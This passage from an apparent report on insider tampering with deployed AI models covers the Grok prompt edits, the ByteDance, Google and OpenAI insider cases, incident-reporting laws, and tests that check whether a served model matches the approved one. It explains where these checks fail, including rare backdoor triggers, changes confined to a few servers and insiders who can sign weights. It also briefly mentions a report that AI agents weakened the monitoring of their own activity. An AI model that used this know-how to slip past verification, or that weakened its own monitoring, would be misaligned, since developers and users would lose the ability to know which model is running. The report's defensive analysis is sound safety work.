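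xAI already had a review process for changes to prompts. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that somebody had circumvented it. xAI promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also promised to publish Grok's prompts and to set up a monitoring team that works around the clock, as SpaceDaily reported.

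"Unauthorised" is xAI's own description, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that the company gave the same explanation both times. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved. Without a name, a motive or an account of how the person got past the review in May, outsiders can't tell whether the person was a junior engineer or someone senior enough to overrule a reviewer.

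Both changes were clumsy. Users could read the February line, and the May instruction made Grok bring up South Africa in a conversation about baseball. If Grok had given the same answers only to people who asked about South Africa, many of them would probably have taken the answers for the model's own opinion, and the change might have lasted much longer.

In July 2025 Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", and NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed a directive from the prompt that had encouraged politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. xAI did not blame a rogue employee. It had by then published the prompt, which was useful because outsiders could see the directive and its removal. But publication helps only if the published prompt is the one in use. An insider can edit the live prompt without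 changing the public copy, and users cannot compare the two.

### Alleged sabotage at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, accuses a doctoral intern, Tian Keyu, of interfering with a model while colleagues were training it. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), ByteDance claims that Tian tampered with the code of an internal research project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources. ByteDance dismissed him in August and says the tampering did not affect its official projects or the rest of its business.

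The public heard about this only in October, through posts on Chinese social media. According to Fortune (2024), the posts claimed that a trainee had put malicious code into a GPU cluster and changed parameters, causing up to $10 million of damage. Some claimed that he went to meetings about the problem while "pretending to be clueless". ByteDance then confirmed the dismissal, and in November it sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). Insurance Journal (2024) called it unusual for a Chinese company to sue an intern, and for such a large sum. The company's account is an allegation in a lawsuit, and the posts are weaker evidence than that.

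If the allegations are true, an intern had enough access to disrupt a training project for weeks. The sabotage would not have reached any users directly, because the model was still in training.

The claim about the meetings is only a rumour, but when a model starts to behave oddly, the company asks the engineers who run it to find out why, and the person responsible may be one of them. A company would also find it hard to screen out such a person in advance. In December 2024 a paper with Tian as its lead author won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

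### Linwei Ding and Google

Linwei Ding's case involved theft, but it is the best documented of the five because it went to trial. Google hired Ding in 2019 to develop software for its supercomputing data centres. According to the US Department of Justice, the job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software platform and the AI models they supported.

Between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of this material to a personal account on Google's cloud. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists their subjects, which include Google's AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that joins thousands of chips to train and serve large models. The trade secrets in the case were about this infrastructure, not the weights of any model.

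Google discovered the copying only after Ding resigned on 26 December 2023. Three days after his resignation, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024). The Wire China reports that Google learned this from a tip. Google then searched the history of his network activity and found the uploads. It also found camera footage of a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office, which made Ding appear to be at work while he was in China.

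In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, but the theft convictions stood (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

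The outcome of Ding's case somewhat weakens Banerjee and Aarne's argument that the prospect of prison deters some insiders. Each theft count carried up to ten years and each espionage count up to 15, but Ding got less than a year in total. The ruling also shows how hard it can be to prove that an insider was working for a foreign state, even one who had applied to a Chinese government talent programme.

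The judge called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The 19-month delay in detecting him is more worrying because he was careless and Google has one of the most experienced security teams in the industry. Ding's job was to write software that ran in the data centres, so he could presumably have changed some of it as well, though prosecutors never alleged that he did.

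### The alleged bug at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. No court has decided whether he did it.

The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) gives the prosecution's account. On about 30 September, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that somebody had installed it about two days earlier. Security cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to use the room. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) adds an allegation that security staff later found a similar device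 in a bag with his wallet and identity card.

Prosecutors also allege that Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family and had booked a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). His lawyer disputes what this implies and says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors reply that their investigation is not complete. On 24 November a judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond.

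OpenAI fired Alfozan and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or copied model weights, source code or customer data. Nothing public in the case concerns tampering with a model, but the case has drawn attention to insiders in general. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* that researchers want AI companies to control employees' access to sensitive information more tightly.

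The complaint cites prompts to a chatbot about building a recorder, which bears on Banerjee's argument that insiders will expose themselves by asking an AI system for help. If the allegation is true, those prompts are useful evidence for prosecutors, but there is no sign that they alerted anyone before staff found the device.

### What California's law covers

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The law treats tampering with weights the same way as stealing them (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, meets the definition only if it results in "death or bodily injury".

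That condition excludes most of the tampering this report covers. If an employee swapped a model's weights and the replacement gave millions of people slanted political answers for a month, the company would have no duty to report it under this heading unless somebody was physically hurt. Even after an injury, the company would have to connect the injury to the altered model, which could be very difficult if the harm came from something like slightly worse medical advice.

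Of the law's three other headings, one covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. Another heading covers loss of control of a model, again only if it causes death or injury.

The last heading covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls or monitoring. It applies only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the episode shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It matters here because AI agents are insiders too. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents had weakened the monitoring of their own activity. California's law can require a company to report an agent's deception even when nobody is hurt, but it requires a report of a human insider altering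 the weights only if this causes an injury, a difference that seems hard to justify.

The law's heading on tampering covers only weights, so it also misses changes to prompts, routing or classifiers. Neither Grok incident would have qualified, even if the law had been in force at the time, nor would the events at ByteDance, at Google or in OpenAI's conference room.

A developer must report a qualifying incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that members of the public can submit them too. Starting in 2027, the office publishes a combined, anonymised summary each year, and individual reports are exempt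 from the state's public-records law. A reader of the summary might therefore learn that an incident had occurred but not which model was affected.

SB 53 may do more through another provision, which requires large developers to publish a framework whether or not anything has gone wrong. The framework must explain, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, which matters because a colleague may be the only person who sees an insider make a change.

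### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required companies to report more cases. It counted theft of model weights, or unauthorised access to them, as a safety incident even if nobody was injured, provided the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act much closer to California's. New York kept a shorter reporting deadline, but that matters less than which incidents companies have to report.

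Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Audits could be more useful than incident reports for this threat because an auditor can ask how a company knows it is serving the model it approved, though auditors may not ask this.

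In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply, and sets these deadlines for a first report:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights
- ten days for a death
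- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The code lists a cybersecurity breach separately from death and injury, so it comes closer than California's law to covering tampering that hurts nobody. An attack that replaced a served model would almost certainly be a serious breach, although the code does not list modifying weights as an example. A prompt edit by an employee using valid permissions is harder to classify. The reports go to the EU's AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities, so the public may not hear of them.

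These deadlines begin only when a company becomes aware of an incident, so none of them would have shortened the 19 months in which Google did not know about Ding. They also give companies an incentive to check their running models less often, because they will then have fewer incidents to report.

### Rare, undetected or unreported

Nobody has published a reliable count of insider incidents at AI companies, so the known cases must serve as a rough guide. They vary widely in how long the insider went unnoticed.

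| Case | First act, known or alleged | Company found out | What gave it away | Public found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, first change | Not disclosed | February 2025 | Users read the prompt | At the same time |
| Grok, second change | 14 May 2025 | Within hours | Irrelevant replies | The same day |
| ByteDance | June 2024 | By August 2024 | Not disclosed | October 2024, from social media |
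| Google | May 2022 | December 2023 | A tip | March 2024, from an indictment |
| OpenAI | About 28 September 2026 | About 30 September 2026 | Staff found the device | October 2026, from a criminal complaint |

The companies appear to have found the Grok changes and the alleged bug quickly because each left visible signs. Ding's copying left only log entries, which nobody searched until there was another reason to suspect him. A careful change to a served model would be more like Ding's case than Grok's, unless its effects were obvious to users.

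Some companies also stay silent until an incident becomes public. ByteDance said nothing publicly for about two months after dismissing its intern, and spoke only once others had. xAI explained the Grok changes after thousands of people could already see them. The public learned of the Google and OpenAI cases through the courts, although both companies had cooperated with the authorities. Still, AI companies do sometimes publish embarrassing failures, as Anthropic did with the classifiers that had blocked nothing for eleven months. Large incidents are also hard to keep quiet when many employees know about them, as happened at ByteDance.

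A simple calculation shows how much the lack of public cases can tell us. Let p be the chance that a case of tampering becomes public, which requires the company to notice it and the news to get out. If there have been n cases, and each becomes public independently of the others, the chance that all of them stay hidden is:

(1 − p)^n

For crude sabotage, p is probably high because users would complain. If p were 90%, the chance that two such cases both stayed hidden would be only 1%. For a subtle change, p could be very low. If p were 5%, there would be a 36% chance that 20 cases had all stayed hidden. These values are only illustrations, but they show why the lack of recorded cases is good evidence against crude attacks on frontier models but poor evidence against subtle ones.

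The motives in the known cases are a better reason to expect that some incidents have stayed hidden. The employee who made the February change to Grok reportedly meant to help, ByteDance blames its incident on a grievance over resources, and Ding wanted to build his own company. People in every industry act on motives like these, and a security programme aimed only at foreign spies would have missed most of these cases.

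Small unauthorised changes to prompts and settings are therefore probably more common than the public record suggests. Malicious changes to a frontier model's weights are probably still rare, partly because an insider can usually influence the model's answers more easily by editing its prompt.

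## Detecting a changed model: production accidents and verification tests

Nobody knows how often people tamper with served models, but accidents give some idea of how quickly a company would notice. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's serving systems made some of Claude's answers worse, and the company took about a month to find and fix the first fault. Researchers have also built tests that compare a served model with a trusted copy. These tests are good at detecting a model that differs on every request, but poor at detecting a change that affects only a few requests.

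### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic traced the trouble of August and September 2025 to three unrelated faults, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes:

- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once).
- A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted some of the text from Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.
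- A bug in a compiler, which translates code into instructions for a chip, disrupted the step that picks out the likeliest next tokens. It affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

According to Anthropic's postmortem, the routing error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests when it began on 5 August and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) states that the faults went undetected for weeks despite reaching 16% of requests at peak. This is true but makes the monitoring look worse than it was, because the peak came only four days before the fix.

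Users noticed the problems before Anthropic's own checks detected them. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts, and obvious syntax errors in code. By late August developers were sharing examples on Reddit, X and YouTube, and some suspected that Anthropic had quietly changed its models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic replied that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

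According to the postmortem, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A model that writes one wrong token can still reach the right answer, so its test score barely changes. The company's privacy rules also slowed the search, because engineers could not freely read the conversations in which users had seen problems. The same rules would hinder an investigation into tampering.

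The faults were also hard to tell apart. Anthropic's public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two faults on 9 September, but the postmortem eight days later described three. The three changes behind the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 were similarly hard to separate. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), each change affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so users reported very different symptoms.

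After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous monitoring. These did not prevent the complaints of the following spring, but Willison (2026) points out that the later problems were in the software around the model, which a test of the model alone would not have covered.

### Chips that calculate wrongly

Hardware can also change a model's answers without anyone touching the software. In silent data corruption, a chip produces a wrong result and reports no error. Engineers at Meta described a processor in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1^53 as 0 instead of 156. A program that relied on this calculation concluded that some files were empty, and their contents went missing.

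Such chips are rare, but large companies own enough hardware to encounter them regularly. *Cores that don't count* (2021) reports a few faulty processor cores for every several thousand machines at Google. GPUs have the same problem. During a 54-day period of training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, six of them caused by silent data corruption (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

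Engineers noticed those six cases because they interrupted a closely watched training run. A chip that makes occasional errors while serving a model might only give a user a slightly worse answer. A suspicious answer could come from such a chip rather than from tampering, and a company could serve wrong results even if its copies of the weights are perfect.

### Comparing files and comparing answers

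A company can check a served model by comparing its stored files with a reference hash, or by comparing its answers with those of a trusted copy.

A hash check reliably shows whether a model file has been altered. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash, so the chance that an altered file would match by accident is about 1 in 2^256, and there are practically no false alarms. Hashing a one-terabyte model takes only 200 seconds on a server that can process five gigabytes a second. Banerjee and Aarne consider hash checks the most promising defence against model swaps, and recommend that developers sign checkpoints and verify where they came from at every stage of development.

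Comparing answers gives much less certainty but covers more of the system, because an answer depends on the weights in memory, the prompt, the routing and the chip.

| What has changed | Would a hash of the stored weights reveal it? | Would a comparison of answers reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The weight file | Yes, if someone checks it after the change | Usually, if ordinary answers differ |
| Only the weights in GPU memory | No | Usually, if ordinary answers differ and the test reaches that machine |
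| The system prompt | No | Often, if the test goes through the application that uses the prompt |
| The routing, so that some users get another approved model | No | Yes, if it affects enough requests |
| A chip that has begun to calculate wrongly | No | Perhaps, if the test reaches that chip |
| The weight file, with harm only after a rare trigger | Yes | Probably not, unless the change has side effects |

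The accidents at Anthropic all fall in the rows where a hash check finds nothing. In the last row, only a hash check finds the change, because it detects any change to a file, regardless of its effect. A company therefore needs both kinds of check.

An attacker who controls the server could also fake the result of a hash check that runs on it, so security engineers want the hardware itself to attest to what is running.

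### Why a healthy model varies

Comparing answers is complicated because a model can reply differently to the same question. Most services deliberately add some randomness when they choose each token, which makes the text less repetitive. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At temperature zero, the model always takes the token it rates highest, so it should in theory always give the same answer to the same question.

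In practice they are not, because computers round numbers. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding 0.4 again still gives 100. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still matters, and that order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests are in the batch. When two tokens have almost equal ratings, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and everything after that token may then differ.

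Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model received the same input 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues sent 100 questions to commercial services and to their own copies of two small models, and the answers never matched exactly. Special software can remove most of this variation when the hardware and code stay the same, but large services often use several kinds of chip, as Anthropic does.

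A test therefore has to determine whether two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. It may raise a false alarm about an unchanged model or miss a real change. Researchers usually fix the false-alarm rate at 1% or 5% and then measure the test's power, the share of real changes it catches.

### Tests for outsiders

A customer usually sees only the text of the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a test for this situation. The tester sends the same 20 to 25 prompts to the service and to a trusted copy, about ten times each, and counts the positions at which pairs of answers have the same token. Calling that count the agreement, the test measures:

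distance = (average agreement within the service's answers) + (average agreement within the trusted copy's answers) − 2 × (average agreement between the two sets)

If both sets come from the same model, the distance should be close to zero. To judge whether a larger distance could be due to chance, the tester can pool the two sets, split them at random many times, and see how often a random split gives a distance at least as large.

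With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as watermarking and quantisation (storing weights in a more compact format). It detected every replacement of one model with another, except for some swaps within the Llama family, where its power was around 75%. It also usually detected when the researchers had trained a Llama model for just 42 more steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This is encouraging because it suggests that training hidden behaviour into a model may also change its ordinary answers.

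In the summer of 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that 11 of them differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's versions failed every test, and one was about as far from the real Llama model as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. These differences don't show tampering, because providers compress models to save money and some may have set them up badly. Gao's co-author Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses the connection and says that Together did not see the results before publication.

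Cai and colleagues got weaker results with the same method. On smaller models, its power to detect quantisation stayed below 20% and was often close to the 5% that false alarms alone would produce. It did better on larger models, but its power fell to about 5% when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantised version. Anthropic's routing error affected less than a fifth of requests even in its worst hour, although its effects may have been easier to detect than those of quantisation.

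Other simple checks did no better. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell compressed models from the originals by their writing, but the classifiers were right about half the time, as often as guessing would be. Compression also hardly changed benchmark scores. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test and 77.8% after compression, and the compressed version did better on a harder science test.

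Newer tests get more information from each request. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use questions with a fixed set of possible answers, such as asking a model to pick a number at random. Models have favourite numbers, and different models have different favourites. The tester asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the pattern of replies with a stored record of the real model's replies. Each question gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if nothing had changed. The test combines the five as follows:

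T = average of tan[π × (0.5 − p)]

A question with p = 0.5 contributes 0, and one with p = 0.0001 contributes about 3,183. If one of the five questions has p = 0.0001 and the other four have p = 0.5, T is about 637, which gives a combined p-value of roughly 0.0005. One question with a very low p-value is therefore enough to detect a changed model, even if the other four show no difference.

Miao and colleagues tested 16 current models in all 240 pairings of a claimed model with a substitute, and detection rates were high. For the four models they examined most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents per audit. Because the test measures behaviour, a change of settings can also set it off, and the researchers say it cannot tell a swapped model from other changes to the service.

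Passing a test also proves less than failing one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the method of Gao and colleagues to test shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and found that one service's GPT-5 differed from OpenAI's. But it warns that a pass does not certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

### Looking for small changes over time

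A customer without a trusted copy of the model can still compare a service's current outputs with its earlier ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) do this by requesting a single token and recording the probabilities the model gave to the possible choices. Their method detected changes as small as one step of further training and cost a thousandth as much as earlier methods. But many services do not show customers these probabilities, including Anthropic's when Cai and colleagues checked in March 2025.

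The 2026 paper by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues avoids this problem by using "border inputs", prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. At temperature zero, most prompts always produce the same first token, and a small change to the weights makes no visible difference. At a border input, the model alternates between the two tokens, and even a tiny change can make it produce only one of them. The researchers prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal strength falls to zero for ordinary prompts and grows without limit for exact ties.

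The method finds border inputs by sending random prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. For most of the services tried, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. The method was run on 131 endpoints (a particular model at a particular provider) and is estimated to cost a thirtieth as much as the next-cheapest method that uses only text.

A test this sensitive could reveal changed weights even if the tester never saw the harmful behaviour. But it also reacts to new chips, software updates and anything else that shifts the numbers slightly, so an outsider who sees an alarm can't tell which change caused it.

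### How Moonshot checks its hosts

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open Kimi models, lets anyone host them, and when a host runs one badly, users blame the model. In 2025 Moonshot released a tool for checking these hosts. *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) explains that Kimi K2's performance varied between hosts and that customers had no easy way to check it.

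The tool mainly tests tool calls, in which a model asks another program to do something, such as search the web. It sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and compares when the model decides to call a tool with when it does so on Moonshot's own service, according to the documentation for the testing software EvalScope. It also checks that each call has the right format. Moonshot's two official versions made 1,286 and 1,301 tool calls in 4,000 requests, with no format errors, according to vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*. The difference of 15 roughly indicates the normal variation. Karvonen and colleagues report that some outside hosts scored only 61% to 72% for similarity.

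Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with the Kimi K2.6 model, attributes a significant portion of the complaints to wrong settings for temperature and similar options. It also reports widespread, subtler differences between Moonshot's own service and those of other hosts. The newer version of the tool includes image tests. It also includes long mathematical problems, because short tests can miss faults that build up over a long answer. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

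Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it benefits when rival hosts look unreliable. But the tool is public, so a host can run it and dispute the result. If honest hosts often differ this much from the original model, a malicious change on one of them would not stand out.

### Checking with the weights in hand

A company that serves its own model has an advantage over its customers, because it can rerun any request on a trusted copy. Karvonen and colleagues built their method, Token-DiFR, around this. The random numbers used to choose tokens come from a generator that starts from a number called a seed. A checker who knows the seed can reproduce them, feed the served answer through the trusted copy, and see which token that copy would have chosen at each point. The score for each token is:

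score = (trusted copy's rating of its own choice) − (trusted copy's rating of the token the service returned)

These ratings include the shared random numbers, so the score is zero when the two agree. For an unchanged model, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, despite the usual rounding differences.

The method distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly with 300 tokens, or a couple of paragraphs. It needed more text to detect smaller changes, typically 1,000 to 5,000 tokens when the researchers compressed only the model's stored record of the conversation, to 8 bits. They also simulated a bug that made 1% of token choices partly random. The method detected this bug easily in a small Llama model, but it missed the mildest version in a larger Qwen model when the unaltered model ran on several types of GPU. It detected that version after the researchers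 gave more weight to rare, large deviations.

A companion method, Activation-DiFR, compares numbers from inside the model and can detect 4-bit compression from only two tokens. The server must record extra data, and the method does not check how the service chooses tokens. Anthropic's compiler bug affected token selection, so Activation-DiFR would probably have missed it, though Token-DiFR might have caught it.

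Both methods require the weights, so outsiders can use them for open models but not for Claude or GPT. Anthropic, where one of the paper's authors works, could use them on its own traffic. If a cloud company runs the model and the maker cannot inspect that copy, the two companies would have to cooperate.

### What 300 checks can find

Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's routing error did at first. A company checks 300 requests at random, and every check of an affected request exposes the fault. Each check has a 99.2% chance of landing on an unaffected request, so the chance of finding at least one affected request is:

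1 − 0.992^300 ≈ 91%

At the worst hour's rate of 16%, 14 checks would be just as likely to detect the routing error. By this calculation, a modest programme of checks would have found it on its first day instead of after four weeks.

The calculation assumes that checking an affected request always exposes the fault, which is optimistic. If a check exposes it only one time in ten, because the model usually recovers from its mistake, the chance of finding the fault falls from 91% to 21%. If 1% of checks on healthy requests also raise a false alarm, 300 checks will produce about three, at least as many as the two or three affected requests the company can expect to find. The tests for outsiders can't be used this way, because they evaluate a whole set of answers together and would be unlikely to detect a change in 0.8% of them.

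The checks also have to be independent. If a service keeps sending the same account to the same server, 300 requests from one test account may all test the same machine.

Behaviour that appears only rarely is much harder to find. If a backdoor responds to one request in a million, 300 random checks have a 0.03% chance of triggering it, and a 95% chance would take about three million checks. These figures assume that the checks resemble real use. If the trigger is a phrase that never appears in the test prompts, no number of checks will reveal the backdoor. A company can partly solve this by checking a random sample of real conversations, as Token-DiFR allows, since the sample will include the trigger about as often as users send it. But the privacy rules that slowed Anthropic's engineers in 2025 would also hinder this.

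### Are crude edits easy to detect?

The tests partly support Banerjee and Aarne's view that crude edits to weights are easy to detect. Methods that detect one step of further training or a switch to 4-bit weights should easily detect weights full of zeros or random noise, but only if someone runs them on the affected copy.

The accidents show how much that condition matters. Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer are a crude fault, yet Anthropic needed users to point them out, because the fault affected only some requests and the company's evaluations were measuring something else. A saboteur who damaged the weights on a few servers out of thousands could cause a similar pattern. The claim that crude edits are easy to detect is therefore fair when a change reaches every copy of a model, but too confident when it reaches only a few.

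The experiments described here mostly concern compression, further training, sampling faults and complete swaps rather than subtle edits, so they do not establish how well the tests would find a backdoor planted with a few changes.

A company that gets an alarm still has to work out what caused it. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every day on one service, will raise about 18 false alarms a year. Approved changes to prompts, settings and software will set off many more alarms. Unless the company keeps a complete record of those changes and checks every alarm against it, its staff could easily dismiss an alarm that an insider caused.

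## Hardware that attests which model is running

In hardware attestation, the processor signs a report on the software it has loaded, so someone elsewhere can check a server without trusting the people who run it. Companies have so far used this mainly to keep data private. It could also help show that a served model is the approved one, but that takes extra steps, and researchers have broken the hardware's protection several times since 2024.

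### From a signed file to a checked report

The chain of trust starts with the model's files. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard way to sign them, which they developed with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. A program lists every file in the model, including weights and settings, with a hash of each, and signs the list with the publisher's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who published the model and that nobody has changed it since. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing models and data, has also adopted the standard.

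A signature is useful only if a program checks it, and an administrator could replace that program. Measured boot makes such a replacement visible. As the server starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it, and a security chip combines each hash with the value it already holds:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program)

Software can add to this value but cannot set it to a chosen number. Changing a program, or the order in which the programs start, changes the final value.

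The model then runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose memory the rest of the machine, including the hypervisor, cannot read or alter. On NVIDIA hardware, the TEE has to cover both the GPU and the main processor, because the GPU's protection does not work without a protected virtual machine on the main processor (*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, 2025). Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV can provide that virtual machine.

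The hardware then signs a report containing the measurements, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a set-up in which a remote checker receives one report on the virtual machine from the Intel processor and another from the GPU. The GPU releases the keys for its protected session only after both reports pass.

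The company that owns the model can use the attestation report to decide whether to send the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design in which the weights reach the server encrypted. A separate key service checks the report and releases the decryption key only if the server is running an approved program.

The user's software can check the report too, before it sends any data. The report includes a public key, and only the protected program holds the matching private key, so nothing else on the server can read a question encrypted with that public key. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* calls the combination of the two checks mutual attestation.

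The steps constrain different people:

| Step | Co-tenant | Cloud administrator | AI company's own staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed checkpoint | Cannot pass off another file as the approved one | Cannot pass off another file as the approved one | Stops only those who are unable to sign |
| Measured boot and signed report | Reveals changed software, however it got there | Reveals changed software | Reveals changes that nobody has approved |
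| Protected environment | Blocks access to memory | Blocks access to memory | Blocks access unless the program itself provides a way in |
| Release of the weights key | Gets no key | Gets no key, unless the cloud company runs the key service | Does not stop those who set the release rules |
| User's check of the report | Exposes an altered server | Exposes an altered server | Works only if outsiders can inspect the approved program |

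These steps constrain the AI company's staff least, because the staff write the program and decide which version is approved. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the company publish the program's source code and make the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the code gets exactly the same file. An outsider can then confirm that the measurement in the report matches the published code.

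The key service is another weak point. A cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the provider then essentially has access to the keys. Anyone who can edit the rules for releasing the keys essentially has access too, including someone who has taken over the AI company's administrator account. A key service on the company's own machine keeps the keys from the cloud provider, but it is harder to build securely.

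The report also describes the software at the moment it was loaded. If an attacker exploits a bug in that software an hour later, the measurements will still match.

### The loader and the model

In the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design, the hardware measures a general-purpose loader that contains no model weights. A company can use the same loader for many models, so a valid report shows that the approved loader is running, but not necessarily which model it has loaded.

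The loader could easily fill this gap by hashing the weights it receives and adding the hash to the signed report, or by accepting only weights with a particular hash. But the design's stated purpose is to keep users' data and the weights secret, and that doesn't require telling users which model is running.

Even without that extra step, a cloud administrator would struggle to swap in a different model if the loader accepts only weights that the AI company has signed. But an insider at the company who can sign weights could do it easily. The loader might also accept a signed model other than the intended one, such as a version that refuses fewer requests.

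### What the available systems protect

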